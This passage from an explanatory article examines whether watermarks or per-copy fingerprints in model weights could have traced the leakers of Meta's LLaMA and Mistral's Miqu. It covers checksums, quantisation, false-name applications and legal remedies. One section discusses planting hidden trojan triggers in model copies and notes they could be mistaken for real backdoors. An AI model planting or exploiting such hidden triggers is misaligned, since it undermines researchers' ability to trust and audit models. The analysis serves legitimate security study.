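The article was most likely describing the download link. The script was in the same torrent as the weights, so a reporter could easily have described an identifier in the torrent as one in the model. Presser examined the files and explained how the link worked, which makes this explanation much stronger. There is no good evidence of a mark inside the weights.

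It is not known whether Meta traced the leaker. The company refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research, said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". She could have meant that an approved researcher shared the files, or that someone obtained access under false pretences.

### Did every researcher get the same file?

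The weights could have identified the leaker only if researchers received different files, and comparing checksums could show whether they did. Several people published or used checksums for LLaMA, but most of these checksums are weaker evidence than they seem.

Meta's download script fetched a list of checksums along with the models and checked the files against it. The list came through the recipient's own link, so Meta could have prepared a different one for each recipient. A match showed only that the download had arrived intact, so it didn't rule out a marked copy.

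Presser's test has a similar problem. Presser downloaded the models from Meta and then opened the torrent, and the torrent software immediately recognised the files as complete. The two sets were therefore identical, but both had come through the same recipient's link. The test shows that the leaker had not altered the files, but not what Meta sent to anyone else.

Checksums shared by many people are better evidence. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, kept one list for all users. *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"* (sw, 2023) restored the list that March after another contributor had deleted it, and *platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums* (KASR, 2023) added a tool for checking files automatically. The list would have been of little use if each approved researcher had received different files. But many llama.cpp users may have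 had the leaked files, which would match each other either way.

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, relied even more heavily on identical files. It fine-tuned the 30-billion-weight LLaMA (which Meta also calls the 33-billion model) and published only the differences between its model and the original, which users had to combine with their own copy of LLaMA.

The calculation compares the files bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose part of a LLaMA file is 1011 and the same part of the fine-tuned model is 1001. OpenAssistant would publish 0010, and users would flip the third bit of their own copy. A user with 1011 would get the correct 1001, but one whose marked copy had 1010 would get 1000.

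OpenAssistant therefore published checksums for the LLaMA files and warned users that if theirs did not match, "there is a problem". That warning would make little sense if licensed copies routinely differed. Marking copies would also create a practical problem, because a faint pattern would put small errors into the combined model and reordered neurons would make its output nonsense.

The most direct evidence comes from Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official model and told The Verge that they matched. If Di Ferrante compared the weights themselves with those in a separately issued copy, at least two recipients had the same file. But The Verge does not explain how the comparison worked, and comparing file sizes or typical answers would have missed a faint mark.

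This evidence makes it likely, but does not prove, that Meta sent everyone the same weights. Two researchers with separate official downloads could settle the question in minutes by comparing checksums.

### What kind of watermark did Miqu have?

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted miqu-1-70b, a quantised model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", and some suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model.

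Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch did not say that the watermark had identified the customer, so this may not have been a success for fingerprinting. All customers' copies might have had the same mark, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. Mensch also did not say whether the mark was in the weights, in the model's answers to secret triggers or in the text it wrote.

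Even a mark unique to the customer could not have shown that one of its employees posted the file. Mistral probably learned this from the customer or the employee, and could have learned the customer's identity the same way. With only a few customers, it could have contacted each of them.

The case is also weak evidence that watermarks survive quantisation, because Mensch's statement doesn't establish who quantised the model. Mistral may have done so before delivery, and the employee might then have uploaded the file unchanged. If the employee quantised it, Mistral would have needed a mark that survived the process.

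Another user soon published a version of Miqu converted back to an unquantised format. The conversion stores each weight with more bits but cannot restore the precision that rounding removed. Any mark in the quantised weights would normally remain in the converted version.

### Would marks have identified the source?

If Meta had given each approved researcher a slightly different copy of LLaMA, it could easily have identified the leaked copy, because the leaker shared the files exactly as Meta had sent them. Meta could have changed one unimportant weight in each copy and recorded the resulting checksum, without needing a robust fingerprint.

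Presser found that the torrent downloaded at about 11 megabytes per second. At that speed, Meta could have downloaded the smallest model, which took up 13.5 gigabytes, in about 20 minutes and looked up its checksum immediately.

Meta may have been able to identify the leaker from the download link, without marking the weights. But the leaker could have removed the link by deleting one small file from the torrent. Meta would then have had only its server logs, which at best list everyone who downloaded the model. If 1,000 people had downloaded it, all 1,000 would have been suspects, while a mark in the weights would still have identified the leaked copy.

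| What the leaker does | Download link | Server logs | Mark in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the whole folder | Points to one recipient | Show when and from where people used the link | Points to one recipient |
| Leaves out the download script | Missing | List everyone who downloaded the model | Points to one recipient |
| Also quantises the weights | Missing | List everyone who downloaded the model | Probably still points to one recipient |
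| Applies under a false name | Points to the false name | May show the leaker's internet address | Points to the false name |
| Combines two recipients' copies | Missing | List everyone who downloaded the model | Points to at least one of them, if the code resists collusion |

Quantising LLaMA before sharing it would have made the checksum useless. Meta would then have needed a mark spread over many weights, like the added patterns and codewords that survived quantisation in later experiments. A leaker would also have had a practical reason to quantise, because a smaller file is easier to share and run.

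People began quantising the leaked LLaMA model almost at once. By 5 March, Presser's page quoted a user running the largest version at eight bits per weight on a single AI chip. These later copies would not have mattered for tracing, because Meta could have read the fingerprint from the original torrent. With Miqu, the quantised file was the first to appear, so Mistral had no unquantised leaked copy to read.

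Analytics India Magazine mentions a second torrent with "an alternate set of weights". It remains unclear whether this was a converted version of the first leak or a copy leaked by a second recipient. Different fingerprints in the two torrents would have suggested a second source.

#### False names and borrowed links

Marks are much less useful against a leaker who gives a false name on the application form. The developer would trace the copy to a person who does not exist or, if the leaker used a real researcher's name, to someone innocent.

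False names also let one person collect several copies to combine, like the company that enrols two subsidiaries in federated learning. The developer could make this harder by calling the applicant's institution, requiring a signed agreement or checking identity documents. These checks would probably have been more effective against a dishonest applicant to Meta's programme than a better fingerprinting code.

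If marked copies had been sent through links, anyone with a link would have received the copy meant for its original recipient. If a thief had used a link from a researcher's email, the fingerprint would have pointed to the researcher. Everyone who used Presser's first script would likewise have received a copy with the leaker's fingerprint.

A developer should therefore make recipients log in before downloading, and let each link work only once or from one place.

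### Would marks have deterred the leakers?

The two leaks provide little evidence about deterrence, because nobody outside the companies knows what the leakers believed. Presser thought LLaMA's leaker had included the link by accident. If so, the leaker either did not realise the link could identify them or forgot it was there.

Miqu leaked even though it was watermarked. Either the employee who leaked it did not know about the watermark, or the watermark was not enough to deter them. An employee might also worry less about a mark that identifies only the company, particularly if dozens of colleagues can open the same file.

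Telling recipients about the marks would discourage leaks only if the consequences were credible. For a company, these might include losing access to future models or paying a penalty set in the contract. The recipient's employees would also need to know about the marks, since they may never see the contract.

Even strong deterrence may not prevent a leak when many people have access. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

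1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 86%

The chance of a leak would fall only to about 63% if fingerprints discouraged half of the would-be leakers, and to about 18% if they discouraged nine in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might gain more by giving fewer people access. Meta has not said how many people it approved for access to LLaMA.

### Would marks have stopped the spread?

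Identifying LLaMA's leaker would not have kept the model off the internet. Meta disabled the leaked link within about two hours of Presser's announcement, but Presser replaced it an hour and a quarter later. By then, the torrent was also distributing the files independently of Meta's server.

Presser wrote on the first weekend that "The torrent isn't going anywhere." The later takedown requests removed particular pages, but people could still get the files in other ways.

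Mistral did not seem to try to suppress the leaked model. The Decoder reported in *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* that the model was still on Hugging Face and that the company had no apparent plans to remove it. Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral may have seen little point in suppressing an old model that people had already copied.

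Nor could Meta have limited the damage by cutting off the leaker's supply, because the link already covered all the models.

### What remedy could the companies have obtained?

A fingerprint could have helped Meta identify the leaker, which it had to do before it could sue them. The GitHub complaint asked GitHub to act against the account that published the download script. That account belonged to Presser, who had helped spread LLaMA but was not the person who first leaked it.

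Meta might have argued that the leaker broke the research license, but it would still have had to connect the leaked copy to a person. It would also have struggled to prove a financial loss, because it had given LLaMA to researchers for free and then let most companies use the next version for free.

The screener cases were simpler because Warner Bros. had a clear copyright in its films and the law set a maximum award for each one. Meta's notice to GitHub also claimed copyright, but at the time it was unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Weights are numbers that a computer calculates from training data, so a court might not regard them as a creative work.

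Meta could have refused to give the leaker its next model. That would have been a real penalty if later models had stayed restricted, but after Llama 2 became public, a banned researcher could download it like anyone else.

Because the leaker worked for a customer, Mistral may have had better options, such as ending the contract or asking the customer to discipline the employee. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. The light tone of his public comments suggests that Mistral did not regard the leak as a disaster, although it may have responded more firmly in private.

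Tracing might have helped the other recipients most. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics and make people less willing to share models. A company that can identify who leaked its model has less reason to stop sharing with everyone else.

### Treating models like film screeners

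Soon after the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, suggested in its newsletter that AI developers could learn from film studios' marked screeners. It proposed encrypting model weights or "inserting undetectable Trojans to identify individual copies", and these Trojans would work much like triggers.

Encryption would not have helped once a researcher had decrypted LLaMA to run it. A different trojan planted in each copy could have identified the leaked one, but researchers examining LLaMA for safety problems might have mistaken the trojan for a real backdoor. Trojans would also have been unnecessary, because Meta could have identified the copy from a faint pattern in the leaked weights.

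A film studio also needs to protect a screener for only a few weeks or months, until the film comes out. A developer that plans to publish a model soon likewise needs only to delay a leak. But some developers never intend to publish their weights, and for them the loss is permanent. Meta's position turned out to be closer to the studios', although LLaMA was meant to stay restricted.

### Did the leak do more harm than good?

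The value of tracing LLaMA's leaker depends partly on whether the leak did serious harm. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still hard for the general public to use but any malicious actor could now get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in the same article that wider access made it more likely that someone would discover a dangerous ability in such a model.

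The senators wrote that LLaMA would compose a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also cited people who had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. These examples show that LLaMA lacked safeguards, but not how much additional fraud the leak caused, since a fraudster could write such a message without LLaMA.

Others thought wide access did more good than harm. Presser, who had helped distribute the model, guessed that the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, citing uses such as personal tutors and assistants that run on people's own computers. Di Ferrante argued that open models would keep OpenAI and a few other companies from becoming the only suppliers of advanced AI.

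Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but he did not consider its release "an unacceptable risk" because it was smaller and less capable than the best private models. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, and concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. By that reasoning, the leak gave the public a model of this quality about three months early.

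This is a good reason not to exaggerate the harm from LLaMA, but it does not apply to every leak. If a leaked model were far ahead of anything publicly available, the public might have waited much longer for an equivalent without the leak. Even Presser, when asked to imagine people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, objected only that AI was "not there yet", and thought that it might become dangerous within ten years.
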